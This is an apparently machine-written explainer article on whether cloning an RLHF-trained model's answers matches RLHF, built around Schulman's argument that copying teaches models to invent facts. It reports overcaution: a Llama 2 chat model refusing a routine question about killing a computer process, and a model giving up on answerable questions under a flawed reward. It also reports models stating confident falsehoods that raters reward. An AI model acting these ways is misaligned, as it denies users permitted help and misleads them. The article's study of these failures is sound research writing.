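# Can a model trained to copy another model's answers match one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback?

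## What are behavioural cloning and RLHF, and what would count as a match?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by drawing one token after another. Assistants such as ChatGPT begin as models of this kind, and their developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this training has used two methods. In behavioural cloning, the model learns to reproduce recorded answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, people say which ones they prefer, and training makes answers like those more likely.

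In the RLHF Book, the researcher Nathan Lambert rates RLHF well above behavioural cloning in computing, data costs and time. Developers therefore have a reason to collect answers from an existing RLHF-trained assistant and train another model to copy them. In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that this loses what RLHF had added, and that copying on its own teaches a model to make things up. Whether he was right depends a good deal on who wrote the copied answers and on what counts as a match.

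### What a base model does with a question

All of these models start with pre-training, in which developers adjust the model to give a higher probability to each token in an enormous body of text. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, show that this amounts to making the model's distribution over texts as close as possible to that of the training set. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of knowledge, and it continues a text the way such a text would probably continue.

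Text that follows a request on the web is often not an answer. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. According to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, the model might well continue with similar requests, to explain climate change and then the big bang to a six-year-old, which would be sensible if the first line came from a list of exercises. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike described the model as guessing a pattern as though the request were "text on a random webpage". InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 using the methods described below, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them home.

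Much larger base models behave the same way. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) gives the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, which supplies George W. Bush, then runs on to the governor of Florida and John McCain. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base, has the same fact, but it names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly says that the later training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing and data that pre-training did.

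### Behavioural cloning

The plainest remedy is to show the model good answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes pairs of a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and carries on with next-token training. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability, $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position *t*, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. A recorded token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.9, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01, so the tokens the model gave low probability influence training most. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2*, so the model learns to respond to prompts rather than write them.

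Behavioural cloning uses nearly the same loss as pre-training. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats both stages as imitation learning, and the main difference is whom the model imitates.

"Behavioural cloning" is the older name, from robotics and control, for training a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) to repeat an expert's recorded actions. For text, Chaudhari and colleagues treat the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the model's probability distribution over tokens as the policy. SFT is then behavioural cloning, because its loss raises the probability of the demonstrator's action in every situation the demonstrator met. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) use "SFT" and "behavioural cloning" as synonyms in *WebGPT*. They recorded about 6,000 demonstrations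 of people answering questions with a text-based web browser and trained GPT-3 to issue the same search, click, scroll and quote commands.

The loss treats an error in a crucial fact the same as an error in a connecting phrase. It uses no examples of bad answers, so the model isn't shown what to avoid. It is also an imperfect measure of what people want from an assistant. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass through the data. They made sixteen passes anyway, because more training kept improving people's ratings.

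A cloned model is also limited by the ability of whoever wrote the answers it copies. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training models by reinforcement learning, says that imitation reaches anything one can demonstrate but "cannot reach anything you can only judge". Nakano and colleagues were more cautious, and did not expect a cloned model to win more than half of its comparisons against the people it copied, but allowed that it might by being more consistent than they were. If an RLHF-trained model wrote the answers, the limit is the performance of the model that the copy has to match, so this objection does not rule out copying as a shortcut.

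### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard RLHF recipe, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, begins with cloning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, some submitted by OpenAI's customers and others written by contractors. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers to about 13,000 prompts turned GPT-3 into a rough first assistant. In practice, then, the comparison is between cloning alone and cloning followed by reinforcement learning.

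RLHF adds training based on rankings of the model's own answers. The SFT model produced between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, and the researchers collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says one reason the field began using preferences is that people often find ranking answers easier than writing a good one themselves.

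Nobody can keep a contractor at hand for every answer in a long training run, so a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number *r*. To connect numbers with choices, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

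Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. Training lowers $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser.

Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and the human data behind it are also noisy. The contractors who supplied the training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on one group of contractors' choices, the models predicted choices within that group with 72% accuracy and those of other contractors with just under 70%.

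Then comes the reinforcement learning. The model receives a fresh prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

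The first term is the expected reward over prompts from the set *D*. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and the KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it. It is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the trained model's answers. An answer that has become a hundred times more probable has a log ratio of 4.6, and β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without the penalty the trained model may also settle on a single high-scoring answer. The objective has an exact solution, which bears on whether a copy could reach it in principle.

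In cloning, the answer *y* in the SFT loss comes from a stored dataset, whereas in RLHF the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, generates it. Researchers call such answers on-policy data. If the model tends to write a poor answer, that answer will therefore appear during training, score badly and become less likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trains the language model on stored pairs with the loss

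$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss pushes the winner's ratio up relative to the loser's, most strongly on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. "Preference step" here means any stage that trains on comparisons, whether by RLHF or by DPO.

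Much of the later evidence involves no human feedback. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that one human comparison costs from one to ten dollars or more, while a language model's judgement costs less than a cent. He reports that AI feedback became the default, although leading companies still guard their human data. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while a model's are consistent but pass its biases on to everything trained on them. In mathematics and programming, developers often skip judges altogether and reward an answer for being correct or for passing the tests. Such a reward checks the answer directly, whereas a reward model only estimates what somebody would like. Results from either setting are indirect evidence about RLHF. They can show what on-policy training does, but are less informative about what human preferences add.

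### Whose answers does the copy learn from?

SFT uses the same loss no matter who wrote the answers. But the experiments on copying differ in who wrote them, and this causes much of the apparent disagreement between the experiments.

Human writers supplied the demonstrations for InstructGPT and WebGPT. Demonstrations can also come from the model itself: it writes many answers, a rater or a reward model picks the best, and SFT runs on the picks. OpenAI sold models made partly this way under the label FeedME, which meant SFT on human-written answers together with model answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Filtering can be powerful even without further training. When Nakano and colleagues had their cloned model write 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, people preferred it to the cloned model's ordinary answer 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning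 against a reward model, the figure was 58%. Training on filtered answers still uses the cloning loss, but human preferences have helped select the data.

A model can also copy a stronger model built on a different base, which is what people usually mean by distillation. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) calls this "strong-to-weak distillation" and lists it with training on the model's own output as the two main ways to avoid paying experts for demonstrations. Lambert notes that distillation also has a stricter sense, in which the student matches the teacher's whole probability distribution at each token. That requires access to the probabilities and, normally, a shared tokenizer. Copying the teacher's text requires neither and is equivalent to SFT.

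The last source of answers is an RLHF-trained version of the student's own base model. This gives the cleanest comparison because the two models differ only in what happened after pre-training. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) compares SFT on 39,623 correct answers from Qwen3-14B, a separate model, with SFT on the same number from a model tuned by reinforcement learning. The answers are solutions to mathematics problems, so the comparison concerns checkable rewards rather than human preferences.

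| Who wrote the copied answers | Have preferences shaped them? | What else could explain a gap to RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | No | The writers' skill, and how many answers they had time to write |
| The student, best-rated samples only | Yes, by selection | The student can learn only from answers it already writes |
| A stronger teacher on another base | Yes, if the teacher is a finished assistant | The student's weaker base |
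| An RLHF-trained version of the same base | Yes | Too few prompts, or too narrow a range of them |

### Three tests of a match

A model can do well on one test of quality and worse on another. People preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues found that the same model did slightly worse than a plain GPT-3 of its own size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

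The usual test is the preference win rate, which is how often judges prefer one model's answer to another's for the same prompt. A copy that wins half the time against the RLHF-trained model has matched it. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of equal size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. However, judges can miss errors, and a confident wrong answer can look better to them than one that admits not knowing something. The test prompts also came from the same source as the training prompts, though from different customers, so the figures measure performance only on familiar kinds of prompts.

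Truthfulness needs its own measurements. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found invented material in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. Scores also depend on whether answers must be informative, because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true. WebGPT's answers on that test were true 75% of the time but both true and informative only 54% of the time. Calibration is also part of truthfulness. A calibrated model that is 70% confident is right about 70% of the time. Chaudhari and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training and that RLHF distorted its probabilities, so the RLHF-trained model may be the wrong one to copy for calibration, since a perfect copy would have the same distortion.

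The remaining test is behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training prompts were in English and very few involved code, yet it could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Unwanted behaviour can also generalise. An early Llama 2 chat model refused on ethical grounds to answer "How to kill a process?", a routine question about stopping a computer program. Chaudhari and colleagues trace the refusal to training examples that taught the model to turn down violent requests. A student could reproduce its teacher's answer to every prompt in the training set and still answer a question like that one differently.

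## Why would copying correct answers teach a model to make things up?

A student model can reproduce its teacher's answers exactly without knowing the facts behind them. Schulman made this the core of his talk at the University of California, Berkeley, on 19 April 2023. He argued that training a model on a true answer can still teach it to make things up if it did not already know that answer. Here, a model "knows" a fact if pre-training has enabled it to produce that fact reliably when asked.

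### Schulman's argument

According to The Decoder's report on the talk, Schulman pictured a pre-trained network as holding a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts from its training text. In this picture, fine-tuning adds little to the web and mainly teaches the network a function that converts facts from the web into tokens.

Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". The network already has that fact stored, so this example only teaches it to find the fact and state it. Now suppose the data also include the question of what the Han Solo spin-off film is called, with the answer "Solo", and the pre-training text never mentioned that film. The network has no stored answer to find, but training still raises the probability of a short, definite title. The network therefore learns to give definite answers to other questions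 too, even when it has no answer stored.

Both training answers are correct, and the loss treats them alike. They differ only in what information the network already had, which the people writing the data can't see. These writers can also cause the opposite problem, since training on a wrong answer when the network has the right information can teach it to withhold information.

Having another model write the answers doesn't help. Schulman's example was Alpaca, which researchers at Stanford had made by training Meta's LLaMA model on answers from an OpenAI model. A small network that copies ChatGPT's answers will learn to follow instructions, he predicted, but because it has stored fewer facts than ChatGPT it will also learn to hallucinate more often. ("Hallucinate" is the field's usual word for stating plausible falsehoods.)

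Schulman's remedy used both training methods. Language models seem able to estimate, at least for simple questions, whether they know the answer. Developers can therefore include training examples in which the assistant expresses doubt, challenges a false premise or admits an error. Cloning will teach the model how to write such sentences but not when to write them, because that depends on what this particular model knows. Schulman used reinforcement learning (RL) to teach the model when to write them.

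Cloning may be enough to teach a model about limits that don't depend on stored facts. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2024 interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman said that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. About 30 examples of the assistant explaining that it couldn't do such things largely fixed the problem, and the effect extended to abilities the examples didn't cover. But the chatbot could never send an email, so the same reply was always right. When asked to name a film, it should answer or admit ignorance depending on whether it knows that film.

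### The copier guesses what its teacher could see

Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a blog post of December 2021, had already put the problem in terms of probability. Let *x* be what a demonstrator writes and *h* a fact that the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't. A model that imitates the demonstrator as well as possible must average over everything that *h* might be:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

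Drawing an answer from the left-hand side is equivalent to following the two steps on the right. The first is to draw a value of *h* with the probability the model assigns to it, and the second is to write what the demonstrator would have written on seeing that value. The copier therefore guesses the hidden fact and answers as though it had looked it up.

Suppose a teacher model has learned an obscure person's birthday and states it plainly. A student model that hasn't learned the date can best match the teacher by giving each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. It gives no probability to "I don't know", because the teacher would never give that answer here. The student then answers by sampling one date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365, and states it as plainly as the teacher would. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated as predictions of the teacher's answer, but the answer it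 gives doesn't show that uncertainty.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Gao also applied the argument to actions. If a model can ask its user for clarification, cloning makes it ask as often as the human demonstrator did, even when it knows far less than that person. If it can use a calculator at a small penalty, it will use it as often as someone whose mental arithmetic may be much better or worse. Supplying every missing fact in the prompt would solve this in principle, but nobody can list them all, and the model's output doesn't show when one has been left out.

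Two months earlier, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) had worked through a closely related problem in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert, who has been told which is which, always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on recordings of the expert never sees what the expert was told, so it correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time.

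The trouble starts when the model has to choose a box itself and picks box 1 at random. In the recordings, everyone who opened box 1 found a prize there, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own choice as evidence about the world. It should treat the choice as an outside intervention, which carries no information about where the prize is. Similarly, a language model can treat a date it invented in the first line of an answer as evidence for everything after it. Schulman listed this fault, continuing an earlier mistake, among the causes of hallucination.

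They also simulated a longer game with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the rest. The expert being imitated chose the best machine 60% of the time. In three runs of twenty rounds, a model that counted its own past choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine twice, while a model that learned only from the payouts ended on the best machine all three times.

As long as the expert acts on hidden information, more recordings won't remove this bias, however capable the model is. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the learner makes its own choice and the expert then shows what the right one would have been. That stops the learner from treating its guesses as evidence, but its first choice is still a guess. This does no harm in the slot-machine game, because the learner can soon correct itself from the payouts. A chatbot that answers one question about a birthday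 gets no such feedback, and an expert who always knows the date will never demonstrate "I don't know". To learn to decline, the model needs either examples of declining the questions it can't answer or a score that penalizes wrong answers.

### Which requests does this affect?

Shortly after the talk, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg restated and extended Schulman's argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023). He distinguishes three kinds of request. Some supply a text to summarise, translate or answer questions about, some ask for a fact from the model's own knowledge, and some ask for a story or other creative work. The argument applies only to requests for facts, because a summary's content is all in the prompt, available to both teacher and student, and a story has no correct answer.

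Goldberg writes that supervised training on factual questions "teaches the model to lie". In this argument, a model that doesn't know the answer to a training question may simply memorise it, which does little harm but also does little to help with questions outside the training set, which developers want it to handle. Or the model may generalise from the example, which is usually the aim of training but here makes matters worse, because the model learns to make something up when it doesn't know the answer.

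Under RL a lucky guess may earn a reward now and then, but made-up answers are mostly wrong. Over many attempts they score badly, and the model moves towards answering from what it knows or abstaining. Goldberg adds a practical difficulty. A model that never writes "I don't know" gives RL nothing to reward, so some cloning of such answers has to come first. (The essay also argues from learning theory that correcting a learner's own guesses is more powerful than showing it good answers.)

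Goldberg counts any training that uses an outside score as RL, whatever the algorithm. So the claim that factual questions require RL is broader than a claim for PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. It would also cover grading the model's own answers and then training on the best of them. The essay suggests using human-written answers for the grading, with a second model checking whether the model's own answer means the same as the human one. Training a network to copy the answer "Solo" when it has never heard of the film teaches it to invent titles, whereas grading the network's own answer against "Solo" can penalise an invented title.

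Goldberg also sees two problems with copying a finished assistant. A student model will make up answers when it lacks facts that its teacher has. It may also learn to decline questions it could have answered, because the teacher declined them. Schulman later spoke more favorably of copying as a shortcut. He told Patel that smaller companies could clone a rival's outputs or use its model as a judge, and that this "catches you up to a large extent", though he was talking about assistants in general, not truthfulness.

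### A hundred questions

A small example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a teacher model receives 100 questions, answers 90 correctly and declines 10. The student knows the answers to 60 of those 90 and to none of the 10 the teacher declined. Its guesses are right 10% of the time.

Suppose the student answers exactly the questions the teacher would answer and declines the rest. It knows 60 of the answers and gets those right. It guesses at another 30 and gets 3 right and 27 wrong, for a total of 63 right, 27 wrong and 10 declined. A student that declined every question it didn't know the answer to would have 60 right, none wrong and 40 declined.

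Which student is better depends on the scoring rule. If a right answer earns one point, declining earns zero and a wrong answer loses *c* points, the scores are as follows.

| What the student does | Right / wrong / declined | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1/9 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies when the teacher answers and declines | 63 / 27 / 10 | 63 | 60 | 36 | −18 |
| Answers every question | 64 / 36 / 0 | 64 | 60 | 28 | −44 |
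| Declines whatever it doesn't know | 60 / 0 / 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the clone scores 36 and the cautious student 60. If wrong answers lose no points, the clone scores 63 and the cautious student still scores 60. The student that answers everything then scores highest, at 64, though it makes the most things up. A model trained by RL with no penalty for errors would learn to behave like that student, and so would make up more than the clone does. RL can therefore stop a model from making things up only if its reward makes a wrong answer worse than no answer.

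The damage also depends on how much the two models' knowledge differs. If the student knew all 90 of the teacher's answers, the clone would score 90 under any marking scheme. Schulman's argument is therefore weak against copying an RLHF-trained version of the student's own base model, which has mostly the same facts stored, and much stronger against a small model copying a large one. Copying can also do the other harm Goldberg describes, which is teaching the student to withhold answers it knows. If the student knew 5 of the 10 answers that the teacher declined to give, the clone would decline them too and lose 5 points that the cautious student would keep.

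### When is a guess worth making?

Suppose a model has probability *p* of being right. Answering earns one point with probability *p* and costs *c* points with probability 1 − *p*, while declining earns nothing. The model should answer if

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any chance of being right justifies an answer. With a penalty of 1, the chance of being right must be above 50% to justify answering. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Guesses in the example were right 10% of the time, so at a penalty of 1/9 they neither gain nor lose points on average, and all three students tie.

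Kalai and colleagues argue that if users want answers only when the model is more than *t* confident, tests should deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that answering beats abstaining only above that threshold. They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each test question, so that one model could adapt to any threshold. Most tests don't do this, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They prove that under such marking, abstaining is never the best choice, however unlikely the model is to be right.

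A reward for declining shifts the threshold as well. If the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and declining are $r_R$, $r_W$ and $r_D$, the model should answer when

$$p > \frac{r_D - r_W}{r_R - r_W}$$

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave models 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The models guessed at unfamiliar questions when declining also scored −3, which made any chance of being right worth taking, but declined when it scored 0, which made guessing worthwhile only above a 60% chance of being right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise uses the reward for "I don't know" to balance accuracy against invention. It reports that moderate settings cut wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.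 Training on examples of abstention beforehand could also help if done carefully, which fits Schulman's division of labour.

Instead of declining, a model can give its answer along with a confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correctness with a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. At 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.81 for a wrong answer and 0.01 for a right one. If the reward and penalty have equal weight, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right, given with confidence $p$, scores $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, which is never less, so a model can't gain by being wrong on purpose.

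Small mistakes in a reward can still train the wrong behavior. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 500 RL steps with a flawed confidence reward. On one question, the model gave up in six of eight attempts, though it could have made an educated guess.

All of this assumes the model has some usable estimate of *p*. Schulman told Patel that models have some calibration about what they know. Their wording reflects it only weakly. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged about 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Answers without a hedge were still wrong 40% of the time, so a reader could not rely on a confident tone.

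### Could training add the missing fact?

The first commenters on Goldberg's essay questioned whether a model's web of facts stays fixed during fine-tuning. Developers often update all of a network's weights in fine-tuning, as they do in pre-training. Training on "Solo" might then store the missing fact, and the model would answer correctly the next time someone asked.

It might for that film, but users can ask about far more facts than any set of training answers covers. On everything else, the model relies on the general habit it picked up in training. Storing new facts may also cause errors. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the extra errors to forgetting, in which the network loses some facts it already had as it takes in unknown ones. The paper separately measures how well a model learns new facts and how well it keeps known facts that were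 left out of fine-tuning. This diagnosis differs from Schulman's. If forgetting is the cause, training needs to protect known facts rather than teach the model when to stop guessing.

Pre-training also produces models that make things up, although the commenters assumed it doesn't teach them to. Gao treats a base model as a clone of everyone who wrote its training text, and those people mostly wrote about things they knew. Kalai and colleagues show that even error-free training text leads to false statements where facts follow no pattern. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Fine-tuning therefore starts from a model that already makes things up, and the practical question is whether copying makes the problem worse.

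### Could the training answers be changed to fit the student?

A more serious objection is that we could change the data instead of the loss. In the example, someone could replace the 30 training answers that the student doesn't know with "I don't know". A student that copied the new answers perfectly would score 60 whatever the penalty, the same as the cautious student, without any RL.

This works in principle, which weakens the claim that only RL can teach a model to recognize what it doesn't know. But it requires finding out what the student knows, for instance by asking the base model each question a dozen times and counting the errors. The training data then no longer come from the teacher alone, and they suit only that student. Goldberg might well call this RL, since it scores the student's own attempts.

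How one measures the base model's knowledge matters a good deal. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several ways of fitting training answers to a base model. One method, which used the model's own generated answers, made it no more factual than ordinary SFT did. The largest gains came from checking whether the base model could consistently recall each claim and rewriting the answers to match, but the resulting models covered fewer facts and refused more questions that they could have answered. *PRISM* (2026) reviews remedies that take less work, such as dropping examples about unfamiliar things, or using softer targets so that training doesn't push the model towards complete certainty on every word.

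Schulman accepted a version of this objection. Patel asked whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman replied that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because it is hard to train a model to fit text that it could not have produced itself. But he said that several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs could have come "pretty close". That is still supervised training, but the answers start from what the model can already write.

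### Does a ranking tell the model how wrong it was?

OpenAI's version of RLHF relied on raters' rankings and set no penalty like *c*. According to The Decoder, Schulman conceded in the talk that a ranking shows which of two answers is better but doesn't usefully measure how much better or more correct it is.

The gap between two answers' reward scores depends only on how reliably raters prefer one to the other. If raters prefer the right date to one that is a day off in 95% of comparisons, and prefer it to one that is a century off just as often, both wrong dates score 2.9 points below the right one. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore comes from raters' preferences, and nobody sets it deliberately. Suppose raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 88% of the time, a lead of two points, and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 73% of the time, a lead of one point. Answering then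 earns more reward on average whenever the model's chance of being right is above one third, so the model should sometimes answer even when it is probably wrong.

That assumes raters can spot the error. They may lack the information to check a claim, and Schulman said their approval rests on "what's convincing, what sounds right". If a confident falsehood scores higher than an honest "I don't know", the threshold falls below zero and the model should never decline to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this happens often, because raters tend to prefer fluent, confident answers and reward models learn this preference. Errors are even harder to spot in long answers, which may contain one false statement among many true ones, or one bug in a hundred lines of code.

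The KL penalty on moving away from the SFT model also makes it harder for RLHF to correct any overconfidence that cloning has caused. Gao notes that the penalty is as large for a change that improves calibration as for any other change of the same size.

A commenter on Goldberg's essay had a more direct reason for doubt. In OpenAI's own measurements for InstructGPT, the models trained only with supervised fine-tuning made things up less than those also trained with RLHF.

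## Do experiments show that copying causes invention and that RL cures it?

In OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT, cloning made GPT-3 invent less, and RLHF then reversed part of that improvement. Both results seem to contradict Schulman, but OpenAI collected the figures for a general evaluation, and they have little bearing on facts that a model must recall. Later researchers tested his argument more directly. Some varied the number of unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data and counted the model's errors afterwards. Others compared SFT with RL on questions that the model could decline to answer.

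### Training on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which factual questions a base model could answer from memory. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They put each question in ten different prompts. For each prompt, they collected one answer generated by always choosing the most likely token and 16 answers sampled at random. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the facts. For another 24%, the answer generated from the most likely tokens was right in all ten prompts. The rest fell in between.

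The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of correct answers, changing only the share of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so memorising the training answers could not help. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples had done almost no harm, since a model trained without them scored about the same. After 50 passes, the model reproduced every training answer, and the unknown examples were clearly harming its test accuracy.

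A simple formula fitted to all these runs accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the set is known and half is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and learning the unknown half should lower its score to 36.4%. In the run with such a set, accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

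The harm also spread to types of question missing from the training set, though the two weights shrank to +3.2 and −3.0 for these questions. For example, learning the locations of obscure places could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

Training on unknown facts alone had the largest effect. Accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. Most of the loss came from questions the base model could already answer. On questions the base model had answered correctly with all ten prompts, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

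Schulman expected a model to guess where it had no fact stored, whereas this model got worse at recalling facts it did have. The experiment could hardly have shown extra guessing, because the model answered every question both before and after the extra training. Gekhman and colleagues think it learned a general habit of answering without drawing on what it knows, citing the spread of errors across question types. But a 2026 paper described earlier attributes such errors to forgetting, which could spread in the same way. Under either explanation, training on correct answers caused false statements because this model didn't already know those answers.

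Most developers make far fewer than fifty passes, so the worst figures overstate the usual danger. But Ouyang and colleagues made sixteen passes over InstructGPT's demonstrations because raters liked the results. The models and data differ, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but a developer who stops when ratings peak may still train long enough for unknown facts to do harm.

Dropping every uncertain fact from the training data isn't the best precaution either. A model trained only on facts the base model always got right reached 40.5% accuracy, while one trained on facts the base model got right with only some prompts reached 43.6%. The model seems to need training on facts it recalls only some of the time.

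Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short answers. For longer answers, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that fine-tuning on more factual answers does not necessarily produce a more factual model. According to Gekhman and colleagues, *FLAME* compared training on text that a pre-trained model had written from memory with training on text it had written using retrieved documents. Training on the second kind made the model less factual, probably because the documents brought in facts it didn't know. A student that copies a better-informed teacher is in much the same position. Lin and colleagues also found that the usual sequence of SFT and RL often increased the number of false statements, and traced causes to both stages.

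### Wrong answers follow the training answers

Kang and colleagues studied something closer to the habit that Schulman described. They argued that when a model can't work out the answer to a training question, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. They predicted that it would then make the same blind guess on any unfamiliar question.

They tested this with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on the multiple-choice exam questions of the MMLU benchmark. In one training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. The models trained on these two sets both did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities drifted towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's drifted towards B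 and C.

The researchers next used trivia questions with free answers, and judged familiarity by how many of the base model's 12 attempts were wrong. They trained three models:

- The first learned the true answer to every question, and gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- The second learned "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, and on unfamiliar test questions it increasingly said so.
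- The third saw "I don't know" just as often, but attached to questions picked at random. It declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate.

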